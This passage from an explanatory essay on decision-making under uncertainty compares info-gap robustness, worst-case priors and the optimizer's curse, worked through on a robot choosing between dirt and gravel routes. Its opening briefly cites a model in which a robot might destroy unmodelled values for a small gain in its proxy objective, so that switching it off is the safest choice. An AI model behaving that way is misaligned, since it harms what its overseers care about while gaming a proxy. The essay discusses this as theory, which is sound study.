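The rule assumes that someone can say which priors are reasonable. It gives no protection if the set is too narrow to include the true prior. But if the set is so wide that the prior mean could be any number, both routes have unlimited downsides and the rule can't choose between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has an extreme case of this. If the robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy, switching it off at once gives the best worst case, a gain of zero. They call this result unsatisfying and avoid it by assuming that the robot never wastes resources.

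Ben-Haim asked where the probability distributions would come from, and he proposes a method called info-gap that does without them. The agent first decides on a result that would be good enough, q. It then chooses the action that allows the largest error in its estimate while still achieving q. Aiming for "good enough" instead of the best is called satisficing.

Let s be an action's error scale, for which the typical error σ will do, and suppose the true value lies within h error scales of the estimate:

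$$|\mu-V|\le hs$$

The worst value in this range is V − hs. The action is safe as long as that is at least q, so the largest tolerable h, called the robustness, is

$$\hat h=\frac{V-q}{s}$$

or zero if V is below q. With h fixed at 1, ranking actions by V − hs would be the V − σ rule from before. Info-gap fixes the required value instead and asks how large h can get.

Suppose option 2 has a higher estimate than option 1 but also a larger error scale. Option 1 is more robust when

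$$\frac{V_1-q}{s_1}>\frac{V_2-q}{s_2}\quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q<\frac{s_2V_1-s_1V_2}{s_2-s_1}$$

For dirt (V = 40, s = 10) and gravel (V = 60, s = 40), the ranking reverses at q = 33.3. (It is a coincidence that this equals the prior mean at which the shrinking robot changes its mind.)

| Method | Dirt | Gravel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over priors | 39.1 | 40.5 | Gravel |
| Worst case over two priors | 38 | 36 | Dirt |
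| Info-gap, q = 30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Dirt |
| Info-gap, q = 35 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Gravel |

Info-gap can look like ambiguity aversion or its opposite, depending on the score q that the robot needs. A robot that needs only 30 points takes the well-known dirt route, but one that needs 50 has to risk the gravel route, because the dirt route's estimate is already below 50. Alice has to supply q, and the method doesn't help her choose it.

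Ben-Haim's strongest claim for the method is a theorem on when the most robust action is also the most likely to succeed. When it is, the agent can maximize its chance of reaching q without knowing the probabilities, which Ben-Haim writes in his notes "sounds like a free lunch". The theorem requires the error scales to carry some information about the true probabilities. In his normal and uniform examples, the agent only has to know how the sizes of the errors compare between actions.

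But those examples also assume that the true value is centered on the estimate (k = 1), which rules out the optimizer's curse. Suppose the true values of routes average 30 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the robot needs 35 points. A robot that assumes k = 1 gives the gravel route a 73 percent chance of success and the dirt route 69 percent, so it takes the gravel route. Given the real distribution of routes, the chances are 52 percent for gravel and 63 percent for dirt.

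Having many options to choose from inflates the best-looking option's robustness just as it inflates its estimate. Suppose ten routes are all worth exactly 30 points, the robot's typical error is 10, and it needs 30 points. The best-looking route has an average robustness of 1.54, which suggests that its estimate could be 1.54 typical errors too high before the route fell short, but the estimate is already that much too high on average.
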